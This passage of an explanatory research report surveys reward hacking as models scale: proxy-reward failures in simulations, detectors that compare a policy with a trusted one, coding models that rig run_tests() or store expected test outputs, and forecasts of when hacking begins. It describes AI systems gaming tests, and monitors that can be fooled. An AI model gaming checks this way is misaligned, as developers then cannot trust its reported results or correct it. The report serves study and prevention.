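The researchers also varied three measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer on the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. The same proxy caused no failure as networks grew, so testing a proxy on one measure of capability can miss failures that appear on another.

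The traffic simulation rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly, again with no clear change in the proxy. A developer watching only the proxy would have seen no sign that the true reward had fallen in either experiment.

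A proxy can have a hidden exploit even when increasing model size causes no failure. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score, the true reward. But some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

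### Why a correlation check can reassure

A developer might check in advance whether the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each policy, once early in training and once when the policy's proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower at the second point but usually still high, even where the true reward had fallen. They found a negative correlation only for the highway merge with average speed as the proxy.

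A high correlation between proxy and true rewards doesn't rule out failure, because it is calculated across runs of the same policy. Suppose a small network's runs have proxy rewards from 50 to 60 and true rewards from 60 to 70, and a larger network's runs have proxy rewards from 80 to 90 and true rewards from 20 to 30. Proxy and true rewards could be perfectly correlated within each network, even though the larger network's true rewards are 40 points lower.

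The check might have missed even the highway merge if the developer had sampled ordinary driving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, sampled moments from a policy that imitates human drivers and found that average speed correlated with shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the sample showed almost nothing about the effect of doing so.

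Laidlaw and colleagues proved how far such a correlation can be relied on. Let *r* be the correlation between the two rewards under the starting policy, Δ*P* the rise in proxy reward since then, and Δ*T* the change in true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Then

$$\Delta T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\mu_0(x)} - 1.$$

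Here *x* is a situation paired with an action, and μ(*x*) and μ₀(*x*) are how often the trained and starting policies visit it. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward can't have fallen as long as χ² is below about 2.8.

χ² divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to situations that were rare under the starting policy. If a policy spends a tenth of its time in a situation that the starting policy was in only 0.01 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies is only about 0.6 nats, but χ² is about 100. The bound then guarantees nothing unless the proxy gain is very large. Because the bound holds for a trained policy of any size, a developer could estimate *r* once for a given starting policy and apply the result to a larger network that starts from the same behaviour.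 However, χ² is hard to estimate for a complicated policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues used a second network to approximate it.

### A rerun with five seeds

Laidlaw and colleagues also repeated the traffic, epidemic and insulin experiments, training each policy with five random seeds. For insulin, they swapped the proxy and true rewards, so the proxy put weight on cost and the true reward was health. Training on the proxy without a penalty again produced a much lower true reward than the starting policy. In the traffic simulation, the median true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380, compared with −930 for a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, it fell from about −12 to −30.

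These experiments confirm that the failures recur. They don't test the size thresholds, because the researchers used only one network size per simulation and deliberately chose training settings under which hacking would occur.

But they did vary the strength of the KL penalty, which shows how each failure develops as the developer allows more optimization. The table gives the median true reward in thousands, where closer to zero is better. From each row to the next, the penalty weakens by a factor of 2 or 2.5.

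| KL penalty, traffic | True reward, traffic | KL penalty, insulin | True reward, insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −2.15 | 0.03 | −98.3 |
| 0.0025 | −1.98 | 0.015 | −84.1 |
| 0.001 | −1.73 | 0.006 | −154.5 |
| 0.0005 | −1.52 | 0.003 | −270.0 |
| 0.00025 | −1.33 | 0.0015 | −459.9 |
| 0.0001 | −45.72 | 0.0006 | −590.0 |

In the traffic simulation, every reduction in the penalty improved the result until the last one, which made it 34 times worse. A developer reducing the penalty step by step would have had the best evidence for continuing just before that last reduction. In the insulin simulation, the damage grew over four steps, so a developer could have reversed the change after the first.

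In the epidemic simulation, results can depend heavily on chance near the point where behaviour changes. At a penalty of 0.006, the median run matched the starting policy, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was about 12, nearly as large as the reward. At a penalty of 0.06, the standard deviation was only 0.07. A developer who trained only once at the lower penalty could have seen either a good policy or a very bad one.

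### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

Because the transitions came with so little warning, Pan and colleagues tested whether a developer could at least recognise a bad policy without measuring its true reward. They collected 74 policies of various sizes from five traffic and epidemic tasks. One researcher labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward, leaving out unclear cases, and 38 were problematic. For each task, a detector could compare each policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked. For the highway merge with the speed proxy, the trusted network had one hidden layer of four units.

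Each detector used one of two standard distances between probability distributions to measure how differently the two policies acted at each step, then took either the average or the range of those distances over the run. Each score below is the percentage of cases in which a detector would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50.

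| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted proxy | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Lane bottleneck, misweighted proxy | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

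Every detector scored below 60 on at least one task. The detector that did best on the epidemic task did worst on the merging task where speed was measured too narrowly, and a developer would need labelled examples of the failure to know which detector to use. The scores are also rough. The first task had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the score by almost five points.

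More fundamentally, distance from a trusted policy measures any change, good or bad. A larger network that merges into traffic more smoothly than a clumsy trusted one also acts differently from it. If developers train policies to satisfy the detector, as Pan and colleagues suggest they might, the policies may learn to exploit the detector too.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a related limit for language models trained on automatically checked answers. A monitor that sees only the prompts, answers, scores and updates from training would raise an alarm equally often whether the high-scoring answers were correct or were hacks that the checker wrongly accepted, because the training record would be the same in both cases. A trusted policy avoids this limit because people have checked its behaviour, but that check provides little evidence about behaviour that only larger policies show.

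### How much weight the transitions can bear

The networks were tiny compared with current language models, and the researchers built most of the flawed proxies by hand to study failure. The five detection tasks contained only 10 to 23 policies each, so there were few runs at any one size. Because the epidemic results varied so much by seed in the rerun, a single drop between neighbouring sizes could partly reflect luck, and the exact location of each threshold is uncertain. Four of the nine proxies caused no failure as the networks grew, so the experiments show that thresholds can occur but don't establish how common they are.

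A transition may also be an artefact of the chosen axis or metric. For example, a steady change can look abrupt if the tested model sizes are far apart. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* distinguishes emergence, a change in kind as scale increases, from a phase transition, which must also be sharp. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually. In the traffic simulation, however, stopping on the ramp is a different kind of behaviour from merging, whichever axis is used.

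The traffic failure also set in abruptly whether network size or penalty strength was varied, while the insulin failure set in gradually in both cases. This is some reason to think that the task partly determines how a failure sets in. If so, a developer might learn something about the risk of a sudden failure by studying the task. However, two simulations are too few to establish this, and the rewards in the insulin simulation were reversed.

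### Later tests on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues included one language-model experiment in their rerun. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had 70 million, and the model that supplied the gold reward had 8 billion. Training without a penalty lowered the gold reward from 16.4 to 9.2. They then used another language model to compare the trained policies' answers with the starting policy's. At the best strength of KL penalty, the median run won 51.5 per cent of comparisons, but one of the five runs still hacked the reward, and the lowest win rate was 12 per cent. As with the epidemic policy, whether a setting was safe depended on the seed. The experiment used only one size of policy, so it doesn't test whether behaviour changes suddenly at some size.

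*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on adapted versions of simple grid worlds designed to test small reinforcement-learning agents. The models hacked the rewards there too, and reinforcement learning did not correct the failures. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examined when models with 3 to 8 billion parameters begin to cheat during training. In two models, cheating began as the true reward levelled off, and in two others, it began as the true reward dropped. Both pairs included a 7-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. A developer who measured only the true reward might have mistaken the levelling-off for the normal end of learning.

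The evidence on thresholds in model size is mixed. Steinhardt said in his talk that language models begin to tailor their answers to a user's apparent views only above roughly 10 billion parameters. But the similar rates of exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest no threshold between 7 and 32 billion parameters. For coding models, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold-like pattern with size.

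## Coding models that began to cheat only above a certain size

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang trained coding models of several sizes against the same flawed tests. The smallest seldom cheated, while the largest for which they report results ended up cheating in almost two-thirds of its programs. They also questioned this larger model throughout its training and found that it could explain how a bad program might pass the tests well before it regularly wrote such programs.

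### The same flawed tests at three sizes

The models wrote programs for competitive-programming problems, about 3,200 of which were for training, and saw only the problem statements. A test harness is software that runs a program and checks its results. The proxy reward was the share of tests that a program passed in an incomplete harness, which had three weaknesses that could let a program pass without solving the problem. The gold reward came from a complete harness.

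Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the proxy tests but less than 10 per cent of the gold tests. This definition is based on test results and doesn't require any sign that the model was trying to cheat.

The experiment compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using the same reward and amount of training for each. The final hack rate was 8 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. The set-up also lists a 32-billion-parameter model, but the paper does not report a result for it in the size comparison.

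A developer who tested only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have found about one hack in twelve programs. Incomplete tests always let some bad programs through, so the developer could reasonably have concluded that the harness was good enough and used it to train the 14-billion-parameter model.

It is less clear that there is a threshold. The hack rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling in size between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (about 2.2 doublings), and by 17 points in the single doubling from 7 to 14 billion. The three results therefore lie almost on a straight line against the logarithm of size. On that line, a 3-billion-parameter model would hack about 26 per cent of the time, which a developer would surely notice. But three sizes are too few to rule out a sharp step between 1.5 and 7 billion, in which case a 3-billion-parameter model might have looked as safe as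 the smallest one.

As with the story-writing policies, equal training budgets could make a gradual shift look like a threshold. But the paper describes the smallest model as having converged, so it is less likely that more training would have led it to cheat.

The result at 7 billion parameters doesn't seem to be specific to Qwen2.5. Base models (those not further trained to follow instructions) with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all ended with hack rates between 45 and 50 per cent.

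### What the larger model could explain before it cheated

To find out what the 14-billion-parameter model was learning, the researchers repeatedly showed it problems and finished programs, without any test results. They asked it whether each program solved its problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether it could pass such tests in some specific way while failing the task. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and their scores agreed with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time.

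The programs stayed the same throughout, so any change in the answers came from the model. The researchers combined the three questions into one direct-question score, the share of known hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4.

| Approximate training step | What had developed by then |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model could often judge whether a program was correct |
| 47 | It could often predict what the tests would accept |
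| 100 | Its gold pass rate peaked, at 49 per cent |
| 103 | It could often explain how a bad program might pass |
| 124 | Its combined direct-question score reached 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking began, with a hack rate of at least 25 per cent at two checks in a row |

The combined score therefore gave about 40 steps' warning, roughly a quarter of the time the model took to start hacking regularly. The exact lead depends on the thresholds chosen. The researchers chose 0.35 to describe the results and did not set it in advance as an alarm level, though they report that nearby values give the same order of events.

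The score also helped predict how much hacking would follow. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints, all from before sustained hacking began, by their current hack rate and their direct-question score. The table shows the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Between these groups | 12% | 31% | 56% |
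| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

High-scoring checkpoints that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time later hacked more than low-scoring checkpoints that had already hacked 15 to 30 per cent of the time. A developer who watched only the current hack rate would have misjudged which checkpoints posed the greater risk. It may be that a low-scoring model passes some tests by luck and can't reliably repeat the hack, while a model that can explain a weakness needs only a few rewarded attempts before it exploits that weakness on many problems. The researchers did not test this explanation. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble one another, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 separate training runs would.

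Reading the model's written reasoning during training would have missed about a third of the understanding of specific weaknesses that the direct questions uncovered. The share of known hacks that the model defended as correct solutions also fell, from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent by step 200, when it described 74 per cent as wrong.

The fall in the gold pass rate was a simpler warning. The rate began to fall around step 100, before the combined score reached 0.35, and eventually dropped to 12 per cent. During the decline, the model wrote more programs that passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests. A developer who ran the complete harness on saved copies of the model could have stopped training near the peak without asking the model anything. The direct-question score is most useful when running full tests throughout training is impractical, but the developer still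 needs a way to identify the known hacks that the questions are about.

### Removing the reward for cheating

At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40 per cent and the direct-question score was 0.74, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. Training on the gold reward cut the hack rate to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the direct-question score hardly changed.

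After 80 steps of this training, they brought back the flawed reward. The hack rate returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour under the gold reward would have thought the problem had gone away.

The quick return of hacking doesn't show that the ability to explain hacks caused it. At a hack rate of 3 per cent, there were still plenty of hacks for training to reinforce, whereas in the original run the model first had to discover them. It isn't surprising that the model kept the ability, since recognising why a bad program passes incomplete tests is also useful for honest programming.

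When the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model kept hacking, and between 85 and 91 per cent of hacks used the remaining one. The model became better at explaining that weakness 12 to 17 steps before it used it more often. By contrast, random rewards brought the direct-question score back down over 70 steps to about 0.15, its level during honest behaviour.

The researchers found some evidence that the model used this ability when cheating. They removed patterns in its internal activity that accompanied good answers to the three questions, and the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy outside the flawed tests fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. Removing the patterns also increased ordinary failures on the flawed tests, so the researchers don't regard it as a clean remedy.

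### A warning within one model

A behaviour can therefore have a threshold even though a measurable precursor rises earlier. The 14-billion-parameter model rarely hacked for much of training and then began to hack often, but its ability to explain hacks had been growing while hacking was still rare.

The precursor is much less useful for predicting a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 0.10 on direct questions at the end of training, lower than the 14-billion-parameter model scored while behaving honestly. Both questioning the small model and counting its hacks would have reassured a developer. The developer could get the warning only by training the larger model and questioning it during training.

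The larger sizes scored 0.62 at 7 billion parameters and 0.78 at 14 billion, but these scores may not be directly comparable. In a separate comparison, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.62 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.74. The 14-billion-parameter model was also trained to follow instructions, so much of the apparent increase between the two sizes may come from that training.

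A high score doesn't always mean more hacking, either. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions had the highest score in these comparisons, 0.82, but a hack rate of 48 per cent. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking. A more capable model might also be able to explain most hacks before training begins. The score would then have little room to rise and would give less warning.

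Some early cheating may have no such precursor. In *reward hacking indicators*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI looked for signs of cheating in a 20-billion-parameter model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of exploits and used reasoning that favoured cheating to estimate how likely it was to cheat unprompted. Early estimates were often thousands of times too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later became common from those that didn't. This was an easy test because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material.

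EleutherAI examined 56 exploits from early in training and found that 62.5 per cent contained no words about exploiting anything. The model seemed to have produced them by accident. Later, only 17 per cent lacked such words. A measure that depends on explicit reasoning about exploits might therefore miss the earliest ones, which reinforcement learning could then make more common.

### When small models cheat too

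A 1.5-billion-parameter model can reveal a failure if the exploit is easy enough to find. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes a simulated boat race in which the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all learned to go back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. A developer who tested only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have correctly predicted that the 14-billion-parameter model would fail in the same way.

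Reward hacking can even decrease with size under the same training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images using a reward that strongly favoured refusing to answer. According to a much larger model that judged the results, the share of answers that exploited the reward fell steadily with size:

| Parameters (billions) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
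|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that exploited the reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |

Anyone who tested only the smallest model here would have overestimated the danger of the largest. The largest still wasn't safe, since 55 per cent of its answers were worse than those of the model before reinforcement learning. Whether the problem grows or shrinks with model size evidently depends on the task and reward. Even a small model could exploit this reward by refusing, which takes little skill, whereas finding a weakness in a test harness may take more.

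A model's earlier training also matters. *Countdown-Code* trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles with tests that they could tamper with. Only a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and a coding model with 7 billion learned to cheat. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion did not, but after fine-tuning on example solutions, about 1.2 per cent of which cheated, it learned to cheat on up to 96 per cent of puzzles. A small difference in earlier training thus reversed which of the two general-purpose models cheated more.

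Models may also cheat because the honest task is too hard for them. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them change the tests. Both models tried to change the tests from the start, but their own programs failed the new ones. They then spent about 15 steps mostly trying to solve the problems properly, with little success, before they learned to change the tests effectively. This happened with all five random seeds for each model. A developer who checked during those steps might have thought that the models had given up cheating.

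When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, but the 3-billion-parameter model still returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to training, both models returned to cheating sooner. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors, also reports frequent hacking by a 7-billion-parameter model that struggled with the task. Its developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce the hacking, but that model still found ways to skip the hard part of some tasks.

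These results suggest one way hacking could rise and then fall as capability increases. A very weak model may fail to find the exploit, a somewhat stronger one may find it but be unable to solve the task, and a still stronger one may solve the task without cheating. But a model that can solve the task may still hack if the exploit earns more reward. The 14-billion-parameter model in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues was passing about half of the gold tests before it began hacking.

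### Smaller gaps in stronger coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models did better on a different measure of reward hacking. The researchers gave existing coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could repeatedly run visible tests, which checked each feature separately. Held-out tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the two sets of tests.

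Nearly all the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the held-out tests. The gap between the two scores was therefore smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had some gap. Extrapolating from the weaker models would have overestimated the gaps in the stronger ones, and the visible tests alone would have shown hardly any difference between the models.

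This doesn't contradict the increase in hacking from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because the two studies measured different things. Beigi and colleagues trained models from one family on a flawed reward and counted programs that passed its tests but failed almost all of the gold tests. Zhao and colleagues compared already trained models from different developers, ranked them by a general-knowledge test, and let them revise their programs in response to test results.

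A gap in *SpecBench* often reflects poor programming rather than cheating. In one database project, the agent passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because it had built features that couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. Stronger models would make fewer programming mistakes, so their smaller gaps don't necessarily mean that they are less inclined to exploit a test.

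One of the worst exploits came from a leading coding agent. When asked to build a compiler, it stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up, passing 97 per cent of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

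Testing on small tasks can also mislead. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Length explained only part of the variation, but a developer who tested an agent only on short projects could still have badly underestimated the largest gap on long ones.

### Why comparisons between released models don't isolate size

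Released models differ in data, rewards and safety training as well as size, and their developers may fix cheating in one model before releasing the next. Suppose that greater size alone would raise the cheating rate by 10 percentage points per generation, but better training lowers it by 15. The observed rate would fall by 5 points per generation, and size would appear to reduce cheating. A larger model trained without the same improvements could cheat more.

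The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating in its tests of hacking skills. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained the models. AISI also found that, when asked about their own cheating, models called it wrong less than half the time. The direct-question score avoids part of this problem by asking about a given program instead of the model's own conduct, but it still depends on the model answering candidly.

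A further difficulty is that a fixed set of tasks becomes easier as models improve. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found less reward hacking among more capable Anthropic reasoning models on a set of programming problems, but could not rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder problems. OpenAI's Codex agent, for example, wrote expected answers into its program on only 1 of 145 ordinary problems, but on 4 of 9 problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models hacked more as three puzzle games became harder.

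To isolate the effect of size, a developer would need to train models of different sizes from the same family with the same earlier training, reward and tasks, preferably several times at each size. Even then, the result would apply only to that training recipe. Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, the choice and order of tasks, or the number of attempts per problem could greatly alter when hacking took over, even from the same starting model. Forecasts from smaller runs therefore have to account for the whole recipe.

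## Forecasting the start of reward hacking from smaller training runs

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that takes the whole training recipe into account. It uses a few training runs of a small model to learn how hacking spreads, then predicts when hacking will take over in a larger model under a recipe nobody has run yet. This is the most direct test so far of whether small runs predict what happens in larger ones.

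The models wrote programs for medium and hard problems from the coding site LeetCode. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check each program but did not show them the function, so a model could write its own version that passed any program. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the model's own. The researchers labelled every output "correct", "hack" or "other". A program that solved the problem but came with a rigged run_tests() counted as a hack. Onset, as before, is the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks.

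### How the simulator works

SimHack ignores the network's parameters and tracks only the probability of each kind of output on each problem.

1. Sample 1,024 outputs per problem from the larger model before its training starts, and estimate the probabilities from them.
2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next training step, and draw outputs for them at random from those probabilities.
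3. Compare each output's reward with the average for the same problem, in standard deviations. The real training method does the same to decide which outputs to reinforce.
4. Adjust the probabilities on every problem, including those outside the batch.
5. Continue to the end of the recipe, and rerun the simulation 100 times to get a spread of onset times.

What SimHack learns from the small model goes into the fourth step. Let Δ be how far training has shifted the log-odds of a hack, relative to an output labelled "other", on one problem. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the update is

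$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t),$$

where η follows the recipe's learning rate, *A* strengthens or weakens shifts that training has already made, and *b* adds new ones. Correct outputs have an equation of the same form. SimHack computes *A* and *b* from the batch, using learned coefficients for how strongly an output on one problem affects each of the others. It chooses the coefficients that best account for what the small model did in its real runs.

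In an invented example, a model produces a batch of 16 outputs for each of 16 problems. It never solves them honestly but hacks 0.1 per cent of the time. If one output in the whole batch is a hack, it earns 3.5 points while the other 15 outputs on that problem earn 0.5 each. The hack's score is then 3.87 standard deviations above the average of all 16, and dividing by the 16 problems gives a signal of 0.242. If the learned coefficient is 0.2, η is 1 and *A* is zero, the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.048 on every problem, and the hack rate goes from 0.1 to 0.105 per cent.

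More than three-quarters of such batches contain no hack, and then nothing changes. Repeating the calculation with the average signal at each hack rate gives this course:

| Hack rate | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate training step | 0 | 41 | 67 | 76 | 85 | 93 |

The hack rate at first takes 41 steps to double, but later climbs from 1 per cent to half of all outputs in 17 steps. Growth speeds up because each hack makes further hacks more likely, so the next batches contain more of them to reinforce. A developer who checked 100 outputs at step 67, 26 steps before onset, would probably find no hacks.

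Honest solutions slow the process. If three of the other 15 outputs on the problem had been correct, the hack's reward would have been only 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and training would have reinforced each honest solution as strongly as the hack.

### Ten small runs and eight larger recipes

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all under one recipe. They then forecast when reward hacking would start in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under eight recipes, which differed in the order of the problems, the number of outputs per problem or the learning rate. To check the forecasts, they trained the larger model ten times under each recipe. They also used five of each recipe's ten runs to predict the other five, which shows how well a developer could predict the start of hacking by trying the recipe on the larger model.

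| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty score for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack can predict the onset of reward hacking better than five real runs of the same recipe because onset varies a good deal from run to run, which makes the median of five a rough guide. SimHack takes its median over 100 simulated runs. A developer who did 20 or 30 real runs would presumably get a better forecast than the simulator's.

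Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, the one with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never took over and the researchers record such runs as reaching onset at the last step. Excluding that recipe raises the errors to 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

The last row of the table, the 20th percentile, matters most to a cautious developer. Hacking has taken over in a fifth of runs by that step, so it is a more sensible place to stop training than the median. SimHack was barely better than five real runs at predicting the 20th percentile, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

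The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. The 133 hours exclude the sampling before training, which produces about a million outputs, roughly as many as the larger model generates in 20 ordinary training runs. The developer has to do this sampling only once for each starting model, so the method is worthwhile mainly when there are many recipes to compare.

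Deng and colleagues made such a comparison to choose the order of the training problems. They designed orders intended to delay hacking, then used the four that looked best in simulation in real training runs. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than under four standard orders, and before it began the models wrote slightly more correct programs. The researchers report no real runs of orders that did badly in simulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from choosing orders with the simulator and how much from the designs themselves. Putting easy problems first, which is common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems left for later produce few correct outputs to compete with the hacks.

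SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the rest. In a second environment, models could earn the reward by fitting the examples printed in the prompt. A program for one of the top-ranked problems returned 580986 for a 5-by-5 grid and 0 for almost every other size. Such hard-coding was initially rarer than faulty programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training, so a developer who looked only at initial frequency would have focused on the wrong outputs.

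### What the forecast needs in advance

The researchers knew both loopholes beforehand and had a detector for each. An unforeseen exploit would count as "other", or as correct if it also fooled the real tests, so SimHack could not track its probability separately. The coefficients are specific to individual problems, so the larger model has to train on problems that the small one has already seen. The small model must also hack often enough to show how hacks spread. A model like the 1.5-billion-parameter one that seldom cheated in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues would provide much less information about this.

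The two models were from the same family, and one was about seven times the size of the other. It is unknown whether the coefficients would transfer across a hundredfold gap in size.

SimHack partly addresses the problem of capability thresholds, because it doesn't assume that the two models hack equally often at the start. Samples from the larger model will show whether it overwrites tests far more often than the small one. Only the rule for how hacks spread comes from the small model. The developer must therefore be able to sample from the larger model before training it by reinforcement learning.

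Those samples can miss a hack that the larger model is capable of producing. If the model's chance of a hack is one in ten million on every problem, a million outputs will contain none about 90 per cent of the time. The estimated probability is then zero, and reinforcement cannot raise a probability of zero. Its logarithm is also undefined, so Deng and colleagues replace zeros with a small positive number. This lets the simulation run, but the forecast depends on the number chosen. In the worked example, lowering the starting rate from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would move onset from step 93 to about step 820. The developer has no measurement that favours one of these forecasts over the other if nobody has sampled the hack.

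### Whether the initial hack rate predicts onset

A simpler forecast would use only how often the model hacks before training. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI training runs, presents evidence in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that this rate predicts when hacking emerges. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. They repeated the experiment with six words.

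| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Words that were more common at the start became dominant sooner. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent when training ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe and that rare hacks are "just slow".

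That goes well beyond the data. The three lowest percentages are consistent with counts of one, two and three in 640 stories, so the initial rates of the three rarest words are very uncertain. Even the rarest, at about one in 640 stories, is not very rare. A word the model wrote once in ten million stories would first appear, on average, after about 80,000 of the experiment's batches, by which time the run would be over.

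Deng and colleagues dispute that the initial rate of hacking is enough to predict onset. In their experiments, a model that hardly hacked before training could reach onset quickly, and considerably sooner than one that hacked more often.

Prime Intellect's own results support them on this. In another set of runs, the company kept the prompts and the secretly rewarded word, "silver", the same and changed only how it scored the open task, which was to write a short text that met a list of requirements. When the model had to meet every requirement to score, which it almost never managed, half of its outputs contained "silver" after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 steps when the model had to meet only the easiest requirement, which it always did, and 77 when the score averaged seven requirements and still had room to improve. The company's explanation is that the open task and the hidden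 reward compete to shape each update, so the hidden reward has no competition when the open task is hopeless or already mastered. Forbidding the letter "v", which rules out "silver", made the model adopt the word more readily, because it also made the open task harder.

The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Prime Intellect varied the hack but kept the task fixed, and ranking the words by initial rate gave the correct order of onset. If the task or training recipe also changes, runs with the same initial rate can start hacking at very different points in training.

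In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty with the run_tests() loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times on a hard set of problems, of which it initially solved 20 per cent, and ten times on an easier set, of which it initially solved 49 per cent. All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six on the easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

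Wong and colleagues then doubled the length of the runs on the easier set, from 400 to 800 steps, and saw only minor changes. If rare hacks only needed more training to take hold, some of the runs that had not learned to hack should have started to. One possible reason they didn't is that a hack scores little above the group average once the model can solve most problems honestly. In a group of 16 where 14 outputs are correct, one fails and one is a hack, the hack scores only 0.26 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.87 when all the others fail.

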